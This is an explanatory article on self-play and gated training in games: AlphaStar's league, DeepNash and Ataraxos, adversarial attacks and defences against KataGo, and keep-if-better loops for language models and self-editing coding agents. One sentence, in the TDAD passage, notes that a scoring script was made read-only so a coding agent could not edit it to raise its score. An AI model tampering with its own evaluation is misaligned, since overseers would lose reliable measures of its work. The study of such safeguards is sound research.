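In Jaderberg and colleagues' population of 30 players, a win-rate threshold determines when a player is replaced, as in gating, but a successful challenger is copied over only one of the 30. The comparison uses ratings from games against the whole population, so a trick that works against a single rival counts for less. The copying gradually makes the players more alike, and the system keeps no frozen copies to preserve styles that die out. The paper lists the difficulty of maintaining diversity as a limitation.

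They also trained agents by plain self-play. Agents rewarded only for wins and losses learned nothing. Agents rewarded through the game's own point system improved but levelled off below strong human players, while the full population surpassed those players. The comparison does not isolate the effect of varied opponents, because the self-play agents also lacked the automatic tuning of settings and used a simpler network.

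A closer comparison kept the network and point system the same and changed only the training method, from self-play to a population. In a cooperative test with no opponents, two agents from the population collected 14 flags per match, while two self-play agents collected nine. Training in a population had therefore improved general skills such as navigation and cooperation, but either the tuning or the variety of partners could explain the improvement.

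Two professional game testers later looked for weaknesses in the trained agents. On one fixed, complex map, they learned the agents' usual routes, coordinated ways around them, and were winning consistently after six hours. Training with thirty partners had not prepared the agents for opponents who studied them. When the map changed every game, however, the testers won only 25 percent of games, even after 12 hours of practice.

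### What a league costs and what exploiters miss

AlphaStar's 12 learners each used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, about 16,900 chip-days in total. Only the three main agents played the public, so three quarters of the training went into agents that served as training opponents. By comparison, AlphaGo Zero's gate added about 6 percent to the number of games.

The league also depends on its exploiters to find weaknesses. In AlphaStar's training, the main exploiters did worse over time, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were growing more robust. That is plausible, particularly because the main agents also improved against test players from outside the league. But a main exploiter trains for at most 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours, before it is reset to the imitation network, while the main agents train for weeks without a reset. Later exploiters may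 have failed partly because they ran out of time. They are also more likely to find weaknesses close to human play, because they start from it.

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives some reason to think that AlphaStar's exploiters missed weaknesses. Its exploiters each train towards a specified goal instead of searching freely, and it reports that they are much better at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the whole league.

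### Seeking an equilibrium without a league

A league counters cycling between strategies by keeping old opponents. Another approach changes the learning rule to stop the cycling, mainly through regularisation, which here means penalising the learner for moving too far from a reference policy.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how this works in a simplified form. Suppose each new version responds only to the last one, as with a gate, but pays a penalty for departing from an equal mixture of the three moves. With a standard form of penalty, it plays move a with a probability proportional to

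exp(u(a) / τ)

where u(a) is the move's average score against the last version and τ is the strength of the penalty. Starting from pure rock with τ = 1, the versions develop as follows:

| Version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | What a best response gains per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 24% | 67% | 9% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 17% | 36% | 47% | 0.19 |
| 3 | 36% | 24% | 39% | 0.15 |
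| 4 | 38% | 32% | 29% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 32% | 36% | 31% | 0.04 |
| 6 | 32% | 34% | 35% | 0.02 |

The favourite move still cycles from rock to paper to scissors, but each swing is smaller than the last. The newest version approaches the safe mixture even though the learner has kept no past players.

The penalty can also pull the learner away from the right answer. If rock earns two points for beating scissors, the safe mixture plays paper half the time, but with τ = 1 this method settles at 39 percent. One remedy is to weaken the penalty gradually. Another is to make the settled policy the new reference and start again. One restart raises paper to 46 percent, and more restarts bring it closer to half.

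DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego (2022), uses the second remedy. Stratego players arrange 40 pieces in secret and discover the opponent's pieces mainly by attacking them. According to *Stratego Master*, a newsletter summary of the research, DeepNash trained by self-play for a fixed number of steps, updated its reference with the latest weights, and repeated this until the reference stopped changing. It won 97.1 percent of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs and 84 percent of its games against expert human players on the Gravon website, where it ranked third.

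DeepMind says that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. The ranking supports this only indirectly, because the game is too large for anyone to calculate exploitability exactly.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learns Stratego by playing against itself. Training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both in proportion, which damps the cycles that hidden information would otherwise cause. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars, whereas earlier industrial research on Stratego spent millions on computing without surpassing the best human players.

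The match was also a better test of exploitability than a ranking. It lasted three weeks, and Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could prepare between games to exploit any weakness he found. Even so, 20 games against one person cannot rule out a weakness that he missed. The result also reflects more than regularised self-play, because during a match Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces and searches ahead before each move, which makes it stronger than its network alone.

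Straka and colleagues used an even simpler outer loop for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. Their program always trained against its current self. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it ranked first in all ten weekly standings over a two-month trial. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

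Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so the small budget doesn't mean that AlphaStar could have done without its league. Straka and colleagues did not train a league for comparison. An earlier program by two of them used human games and a population of three models. The new program beat it 22 to 1, and the only loss was due to a connection failure, but the new program also had a different network and a much faster simulator. The closest to a direct test is Rudolph and colleagues' comparison in small hidden-information games, where well-tuned ordinary self-play did at least as well as the more elaborate methods.

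Training for Generals.io also uses a win-rate threshold. The two bases start close together, so a beginner sometimes captures one by accident. The distance increases each time the program wins at least 60 percent of 512 games against an opponent that moves at random. Because that opponent never changes, the program cannot pass the test by cycling among strategies that beat one another, but beating a random player is weak evidence of strength.

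The version that went online was not the latest network but a running average of all its parameters during training:

average := 0.999 · average + 0.001 · latest

Pollack and Blair's backgammon champion used the same kind of rule, with a weight of 0.05 for each challenger that won its match. Here, the average includes every update without requiring a match. It mainly reflects the last thousand or so training iterations. From iteration 4,000 onwards, the averaged network beat the latest network at every checkpoint of three large runs, by 65 Elo points on average, and it was still 32 points ahead near the end. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging preserves skills against opponents that the latest network no longer meets, which would let it replace a pool of past players while using few resources. Averaging also smooths out sudden changes between updates, and their matches do not separate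 the two effects.

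## How does a self-play champion fare against opponents unlike itself?

A training run can show steady progress against its own players and still produce a program that loses to an opponent built to beat it. Exploitability, the amount per game that a best response would win, measures that risk. Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock and paper 40 percent of the time each and scissors 20 percent, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss:

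| Opponent | Opponent's average score |
|---|---|
| a copy of the player | 0 |
| an equal mixture of the three moves | 0 |
| always rock | −0.2 |
| always scissors | 0 |
| always paper | +0.2 |

The player's exploitability is 0.2 points. Games against a copy would never reveal it.

In a small board game, a computer can find the best response to a fixed player by working backwards from the final positions and picking the attacker's best move at each step, given how the player replies. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that this requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible in large games such as Go, with its roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions. They therefore trained an attacker by search and reinforcement learning and measured how well it did against the player. In small games, its results converged to the true exploitability.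 It also learned to exploit an AlphaZero agent.

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on how often the champion can be beaten. If the attacker wins 65 percent of its games, a perfect attacker would win at least that often, and even if it fails, a better one might still succeed.

The true figure is probably close to the maximum for every current Go program. Go has no dice or hidden information, so an opponent who could predict all of a program's replies would need only one line of play that beats it. The same is true against a beginner, though a beginner's losing line is easier to find than a champion's.

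### Training an attacker against KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such lines in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. They trained an adversary, a network whose only task was to beat one frozen copy of KataGo:

1. The adversary starts with random parameters and plays KataGo instead of itself.
2. Only the adversary's own moves become training data, because it has to learn to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.
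3. The adversary looks ahead with a tree search. Wherever it is KataGo's turn in the tree, the search takes the move from KataGo's network. This requires running that network on chosen positions, but not reading its parameters.
4. When the adversary's win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a harder opponent, first a later KataGo checkpoint and then KataGo with more search.

The threshold in step 4 resembles a gate, but passing it changes the opponent and leaves the learner alone.

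The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training for 20 days on one GPU, or 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It exploited the scoring rules. KataGo passed while a few of the adversary's dead stones were still in KataGo's territory, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have removed those stones, but under the computer rules that KataGo had trained with, KataGo got no points for the territory because of them.

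Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the adversary lost 1,000 games out of 1,000. They trained a second one against the patched version, at about 14 percent of KataGo's training cost. It also beat the unpatched KataGo, at every search budget they tried (a visit is roughly one simulation of the tree search):

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
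|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

More search helps KataGo far less against the adversary than in ordinary games. As KataGo's search grows from 4,096 to 10 million visits, the adversary's lead falls from about 620 Elo points to about 160, or roughly 40 points per doubling. In games between KataGo's own networks, a doubling of speed is worth an estimated 150 to 250 points, according to its training site. The gap is large, though that estimate comes from much shorter searches and the gain may shrink as searches grow.

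The second adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a chain of stones that closes into a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. A human would save the ring by capturing the small group inside it first.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives two reasons for the mistake. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that rules of thumb for judging whether a group is safe work for ordinary groups but fail for one that loops back on itself. People can make the same mistake, but they usually learn the exception from a few examples, while a network needs many. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack, he wrote that fights over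 ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from other fights does not carry over well.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponents, and it plays so badly by ordinary standards that it would be expected to lose every game.

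Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Wang's co-authors, adapted the attack much better. He learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. *Human games*, a collection of his games, lists 14 wins in 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. He won even after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent virtually every time. Other people have since repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, SAI and Tencent's FineArt.

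The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. This cycle includes players from weak club level to far above the best professionals. It is unexpected under Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning top hypothesis, in which cycles become rarer as players approach perfect play. The hypothesis can still hold if KataGo is further from perfect play than its results against people suggest. But beating professionals clearly does not guarantee that a program will beat everyone those professionals would beat.

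### Three defences

A single known attacker is easy to defend against. In December 2022, KataGo's training run began using hand-made positions with a ring attack under way as the starting point for 0.08 percent of its self-play games. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the newest network, even when the network used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and its win rate recovered to 47 percent at 4,096 visits, still using rings but building them slightly differently.

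Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others, and trained fresh attackers against each. The table includes the two earlier results for comparison. The cost column gives the attacker's total training as a share of the defending network's:

| Network | Defence | Attacker's cost | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
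| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions for five months | 13% | 47% at 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring positions for a year | 13% | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
| the same | the same | 6% | 91% at 512, by a different trick |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring positions for 1.4 years | 9% | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | training against attackers | 26% | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
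| the same | the same | 5% | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| new network of a different design | transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

(Tseng and colleagues put the first attacker's cost at 10 percent, a little below Wang and colleagues' 14, because they estimate a higher training cost for KataGo.)

From May 2023 to May 2024, the attackers' win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 75 percent, although KataGo was training on more and more ring positions. Each win rate is a lower bound that depends on how well one attacker's training went, so the rise does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat.

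Tseng and colleagues call the different trick used against the December 2023 network the gift attack, because KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. The attack involves no ring. KataGo would normally take a stone back, but here the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the repetition rule. The rule almost never affects a game, so he thinks the network never learned that it is decisive in these positions.

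For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker, much as a league does with its exploiters. In each of nine rounds, KataGo played 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new KataGo. After each round, the new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier attackers, and the new attacker could beat all the earlier KataGos, so both sides made what Miconi calls historical progress. But the last attacker won 59 percent of its games against the last KataGo, and all nine attackers used rings. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but these differences matter little to a human defender.

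Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had never played the networks from the earlier rounds. It won 81 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4 percent when KataGo used 4,096, so the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection when it had enough time to search. Finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them, which limited how many attacks the defence could cover.

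The third defence tested whether the network's design was to blame. KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might favour local rules that fail for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer instead, a design in which every part of the board can influence every other part directly. They estimate that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. A version of the original adversary with some extra training beat it in 78 percent of games at twice that search. (The attacker's high cost in the table comes mostly from the original adversary. The extra training cost less than the transformer did.)

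Network design may still make some difference. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes the two designs and reports that this network cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent in tests based on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games. However, those tests used known attacks, and KataGo's hand-made positions had also worked well until a new attacker appeared.

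Convolution is not the sole cause, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely one. Playing only against an opponent that is equally strong and evaluates positions the same way gives a program little incentive to explore strange positions. They suggest, but did not test, that population methods such as PSRO, or the regularised training behind DeepNash, might discover ring attacks during training and remove the weakness.

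According to its training site, KataGo released its first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began using transformers for self-play in late August, and these are now its strongest networks. The attackers in the table all trained against older or different networks, so their results do not show how the new ones would fare against them. Wu says in the interview with Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it once misjudged. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because fights can combine in too many ways for any set of examples to cover.

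### Why a gate misses a shared weakness

Suppose the current best and the candidate both misjudge rings, as closely related checkpoints are likely to. Neither tries to trap the other in a ring, because neither rates that plan highly. If a ring forms by accident, the side that could capture it may overlook the chance. The match result then contains almost no information about the weakness, and playing 40,000 games instead of 400 would mainly measure everything else more precisely.

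Fixing a rare weakness also barely improves a candidate's chance of passing the gate. Suppose ring fights decide one game in 10,000, and a new candidate handles them all correctly while the current best always loses them. The candidate's win rate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points, and 96 percent of 400-game matches contain no such fight.

Gates might even have rejected the defences that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues tried. KataGo with the patch against early passing was immune to the first adversary, but against the unpatched version it won only 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits. At that win rate, it would pass KataGo's lenient 2019 gate about one time in seven, and AlphaGo Zero's almost never. The network from the nine rounds of attack and defence lost 66 percent of its games to the KataGo it had started from, so either gate would have rejected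 it. Yet it beat the original adversary, which had beaten that same KataGo, so these three players form another circle.

Correcting a weakness does not have to reduce a program's overall strength. KataGo devoted at most a few tenths of a percent of its games to special positions, and its networks kept improving. But the decision to add those positions came from outside the training loop, after someone had lost to an attack.

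Testing against more past versions would not have exposed the weakness to rings either. The attack on the final 2022 network also worked well on a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, so every player in a pool drawn from the last three quarters of the run could have had the same weakness. The gate does not seem to be the cause. Leela Zero had a strict gate, KataGo's early runs had a lenient one and ELF OpenGo's main run had none, yet people have beaten all three programs with rings. Matches between these independent projects would therefore have missed the problem too.

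KataGo's rating graph has the same limit. The project's training site says ratings may be mildly inflated because KataGo's networks play only one another, even though the rating games use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects.

### Ordinary opponents and worst cases

Self-play progress has carried over to games against opponents who simply try to play well. AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 to 0, and KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, which had trained separately. Self-play also removed some weaknesses. An attack that Wang and colleagues trained against an early KataGo checkpoint did not work well on later ones.

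In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost his first game against KataGo and won the next two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. He started each game with two extra stones, a lead of about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. The Korean newspaper report *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026) credits his success to avoiding fights and building territory, which is ordinary Go. Shin needed a head start and far more time to win this way, whereas Pelrine, using the ring attack, could give a KataGo bot nine stones and win.

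PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine had beaten it with the ring attack years earlier, so the description is correct only if such wins do not count.

Whether these weaknesses should count depends on who the opponents are. Typical strength is the right measure for someone who reviews games with KataGo, because they want good judgement in positions that people reach. Many players had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weaknesses before their work. Training hard for the worst case can also make ordinary play worse, as happened with the network from the nine rounds.

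A program's typical results no longer reliably predict how it will perform once an opponent can study it. The opponent can then steer games toward positions the program plays badly, so a weakness that decides one ordinary game in 10,000 can decide nearly every game. Once someone has found such an attack, anyone can learn it from game records.

Exploitability alone is a poor standard for Go because it would probably give a champion and a beginner the same score. Tseng and colleagues propose three measures that can distinguish the two. One is whether a person of ordinary skill, allowed to take over a few decisions, could consistently turn the program's losses into wins. All the defended programs failed this test, since an amateur can answer these attacks correctly virtually every time. Another is how quickly extra search reduces an attacker's win rate. The defended programs did fairly well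 on this measure against some attackers, but not against the strongest ones.

The remaining measure is the computing needed to train a successful attacker. Reaching a 50 percent win rate never requires more computing than training the program itself did, because an exact copy wins half its games. By this measure, KataGo's defences have had mixed results. The attacker that beat the undefended 2022 network took about 2,200 GPU-days to train, while the one that beat the May 2024 network took about 3,700 and won less often. But the computing used to train KataGo had nearly doubled between the two networks, so a successful attack still took only about a tenth as much computing as training the network it defeated.

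## Does keeping only what beats the previous best work for language models and coding agents?

Outside board games, developers compare new versions with old ones in two ways. A language model can train against itself or an earlier version, much as AlphaZero did. Alternatively, an AI agent can edit a program and keep the edit only if a test score improves, which gates new versions without using an opponent.

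### Language models that play themselves

An early example of the first use is self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024. In each round, the model learned to tell human-written answers from ones its previous version had written. The updated model then wrote the answers for the next round, without having to win a match first. The model has nothing more to learn from this training once its answers look just like the human ones.

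*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation game. The same model plays both sides, with an instruction telling it its role, and writes out its reasoning before each move. After the game, training makes the winner's text more likely and the loser's less likely. As in AlphaZero, there is no gate or pool of past versions, so the opponent is always the current model, but SPIRAL does not use tree search.

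After 400 training steps, the small model Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 percent on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0 percent, even though none of the tests involved the games it had trained on. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to only 39.7 percent.

The gains were much smaller for models with more prior training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason gained 1.4. Part of what the base models learned may have been basic. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5 percent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing random moves won 24.5 percent.

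Liu and colleagues also measured how often the network beat its own version from 16 steps earlier:

| Training step | Trained against itself: win rate against itself 16 steps earlier | Trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite: win rate against that model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

Liu and colleagues take the near-even scores in the middle column as a sign that self-play kept providing a suitable challenge. But a network that had stopped learning would also score about 50 percent against its recent self, so the evidence of progress comes from the outside tests. AlphaGo Zero's gate would usually have rejected candidates with such a small lead. The network trained against Gemini had a much better match record but improved less on the reasoning tests.

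Even testing models against an outside opponent can miss large differences between them. Liu and colleagues trained three specialist models on one game each, then tested them on a dice game that none of them had practised. All three won about 98 percent of their games against Gemini 2.0 Flash. When they played one another, the poker specialist won 91.7 percent of its games and the negotiation specialist won 1.1 percent.

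Two variants of the training collapsed. One used an opponent that moved at random. The other left out a correction for the advantage that some roles have, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. The correction keeps a running average b of the results R for each game and role, and training uses the difference:

b := α · b + (1 − α) · R, A = R − b

Here α sets how slowly the average changes. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so if the first player averages 0.4 points, a win in that role counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the network's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 percent. A match between neighbouring checkpoints could easily fail to reveal this fault because both would share it.

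In the language-model experiments described earlier, self-play made the Minecraft team worse against outside opponents in one scenario, but the Core War programs became more general.

### Judges that prefer answers in a circle

A game has rules that decide who won. For open-ended answers, many projects instead show two answers to a language model and ask which is better. A gate could use such a judge, but its preferences may be non-transitive even if it applies the same sensible rule every time. Suppose it compares three answers on three qualities and prefers whichever is better on two of them:

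| | Accuracy | Clarity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
| Answer B | worst | best | middle |
| Answer C | middle | worst | best |

Checkpoint B beats checkpoint A on clarity and completeness, C beats B on accuracy and completeness, and A beats C on accuracy and clarity. A gate that promotes whichever checkpoint wins on more criteria could promote B, then C, then A again. Asking the judge to be more careful would not prevent this cycle, because each comparison is correct.

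*ELSPR* (2025) reports that even advanced models such as GPT-4 also show significant non-transitivity as judges, and that an earlier attempt to reduce it with six different prompts had limited success. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures the share of instructions on which a judge's preferences among three models are inconsistent. If the judge always prefers A to B and B to C, this measure counts a 49 percent preference for A over C as just as inconsistent as a preference of zero, so the paper also measures how far the preferences are from being transitive.

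A judge that gives every answer its own fixed score cannot produce a circle, because numbers have an order.

### Keeping an edit when the score improves

The second use of the rule relies on a score of this kind. A well-known example is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes the cycle as follows:

1. A language model reads the best training script so far and proposes a change.
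2. The changed script trains a small language model for 300 seconds.
3. The trained model gets a score in bits per byte, which measures how well it predicts text it has not trained on. Lower is better.
4. If the score is lower than the best so far, the change stays. Otherwise the loop discards it.

With an exact score, a series of improvements cannot lead the loop back to where it started. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the method's success to its "scalar and unambiguous" signal, since the loss either fell or did not. But the same script can score slightly differently each time it trains, so a lower loss does not always mean a better script.

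Suppose that no change the agent proposes has any effect. The script's true score is always 0.9980, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0010. The loop measures each version once and keeps the lowest score as its record. The chance that the k-th change sets a new record is 1 / (k + 1), since the lowest of k + 1 equally good scores is equally likely to be any of them. On average, this gives:

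| Useless changes tested | Changes accepted | Best recorded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.9964 | 0.9980 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 0.9955 | 0.9980 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 0.9948 | 0.9980 |

Even if the gains came only from luck, the log would show rapid early progress followed by diminishing returns, as in real research, because each new candidate has to beat the best score recorded so far. In a gated game, lucky promotions keep coming at the same rate because each candidate plays a new match.

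A record score set by luck also blocks real improvements. Once the record has reached 0.9955, a change that truly improves the script by 0.0010 has only about a 7 percent chance of beating it. Measuring the current best again would fix this, but if the loop did so before every comparison, half of all useless changes would pass.

Harmful changes can also pass. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that a change whose true harm equals one standard deviation of the noise passes 16 percent of the time. When it does, the measured score improves by half a standard deviation on average, although the program is one standard deviation worse.

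### Reported gains and real ones

To test how much this matters in practice, Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of test items, which stayed the same every round. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that were not used for selection.

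In the main experiment, the final score on the selection items was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the other 600 when the loop used 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it used 256. In another experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. The first four runs in each setting gave these averages:

| Task | Items used for selection | Gain the loop reported | Gain on the other 600 items |
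|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 16 | 12.5 points | −2.2 points |
| TREC | 256 | 5.4 points | 4.3 points |
| Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

The simple rule could still produce large real gains when there was much to improve. In the main experiment, a loop that started from a one-sentence instruction and used only 16 items for selection gained about 14 points on TREC. A larger selection set raised that gain to 20 or 24 points, depending on the model, but made no clear difference in mathematics.

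Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. One rule picked the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Loops with this rule finished an average of 1.6 points below loops with the simple rule, a difference within the noise. A standard significance test did 7 to 12 points worse on TREC because it rejected too many real improvements.

Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. They tested only instructions, so the figures may not hold for agents that edit code.

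Code-editing projects have their own safeguards. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), an agent speeds up a program that finds stable shapes of molecules. Each new version must improve the cost score by more than 0.0001 and is also tested on a separate set of molecules. *MAGNET* (2026) warns that a model chosen repeatedly on the same test items can become specialised to them, and recommends a separate test for the final report.

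*TDAD* (2026) used between 5 and 25 programming tasks to improve a tool for coding agents. The loop accepted four of 15 changes, and the share of tasks solved rose from 12 to 60 percent. Progress flattened after the fifth iteration, but this proves little, because even 15 useless changes would produce about two acceptances by chance, mostly early on. The gain is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. If both percentages come from 25 tasks, the gain is about four standard errors. The project also made the scoring script read-only so that the agent could not edit it to raise its score.

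### When the best version is a dead end

Even a perfectly accurate score leaves the problem of local optima, because two changes may help only in combination.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compared autoresearch, which uses a single agent, with a team of nine agents that discuss ideas before testing them. Both started from a script that the team had already tuned over 50 experiments, with a score of 0.9777. Autoresearch then tried 100 changes and accepted none, while the team accepted seven out of 93 and improved the score to 0.9730. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values. It never proposed the team's first successful change, which changed the order of two operations inside the network.

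Noise may have contributed to the single agent's failure. If all 150 scripts had been equally good, the best score would have fallen among the first 50 about a third of the time. One of the team's seven improvements recalibrated the starting score to account for noise, which suggests that the score needed correcting. Before accepting a small gain, the team tests it again with a second random seed.

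The team still keeps a single best script, so its advantage here came from a wider range of proposals, not from keeping more programs. Autoresearch's simple loop also did well on 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, most of them scored on hidden answers. It reached the 66th percentile of human entries on average, and the team reached the 74th.

Gao and colleagues also checked whether gains carried over to new data. Using one dataset, their agents improved a method for predicting the effects of protein mutations, raising its correlation with the measured effects from 0.747 to 0.840. Without further changes, the improved method raised the average correlation over 217 datasets from 0.657 to 0.700, a gain about half as large. Part of the difference may be due to selection, since the researchers picked the first dataset because the old method did poorly on it.

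### The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The agent changes the tools and procedures around its underlying language model, which stays the same. The system stores every version that still runs and can still edit code, even if its score has fallen, rather than only the best version.

Each new version starts from a parent in this archive. The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

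w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (score − 0.5))) · 1 / (1 + children)

where the score is the share of tasks solved, and only children that can still edit code count. An agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. An agent that solves only 20 percent and has no children has a weight of about 0.05, so weak agents still get an occasional turn.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench and Polyglot, and compared different ways of choosing the parent:

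| Parent of the next version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| none (starting agent) | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| always the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| always the best-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| any version in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |

In the second row, a worse version still replaces the current one as long as it can edit code, so this method is not a gate. The method in the third row is closest to keeping only what beats the previous best, and it achieved about two thirds of the archive's gain on both benchmarks. AlphaZero could safely build on its latest network because search kept correcting it, but a coding agent that damages its own tools has to use them to make the next repair.

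The archive's advantage over the best-scoring version is less certain than its advantage over the latest one. With 50 Polyglot tasks, the eight-point difference is smaller than one standard error if the results are independent. On SWE-bench, the ten-point difference would be about two standard errors even if both agents had been tested on the maximum of 200 tasks. Zhang and colleagues repeated the archive version three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7 percent, but report no repeats for the alternatives.

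The path to the best SWE-bench agent gives another reason to keep weaker versions. Two of that agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A strict keep-if-better rule would have discarded both, though the search might then have found another path.

Selecting repeatedly on the same tasks also inflated the measured improvement. The agent improved from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. Much of the remaining gain seems to reflect general coding ability, because the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, without having trained on that benchmark.

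According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. An agent that scores poorly can therefore be a valuable parent if its descendants do well.

### AlphaEvolve's population of programs

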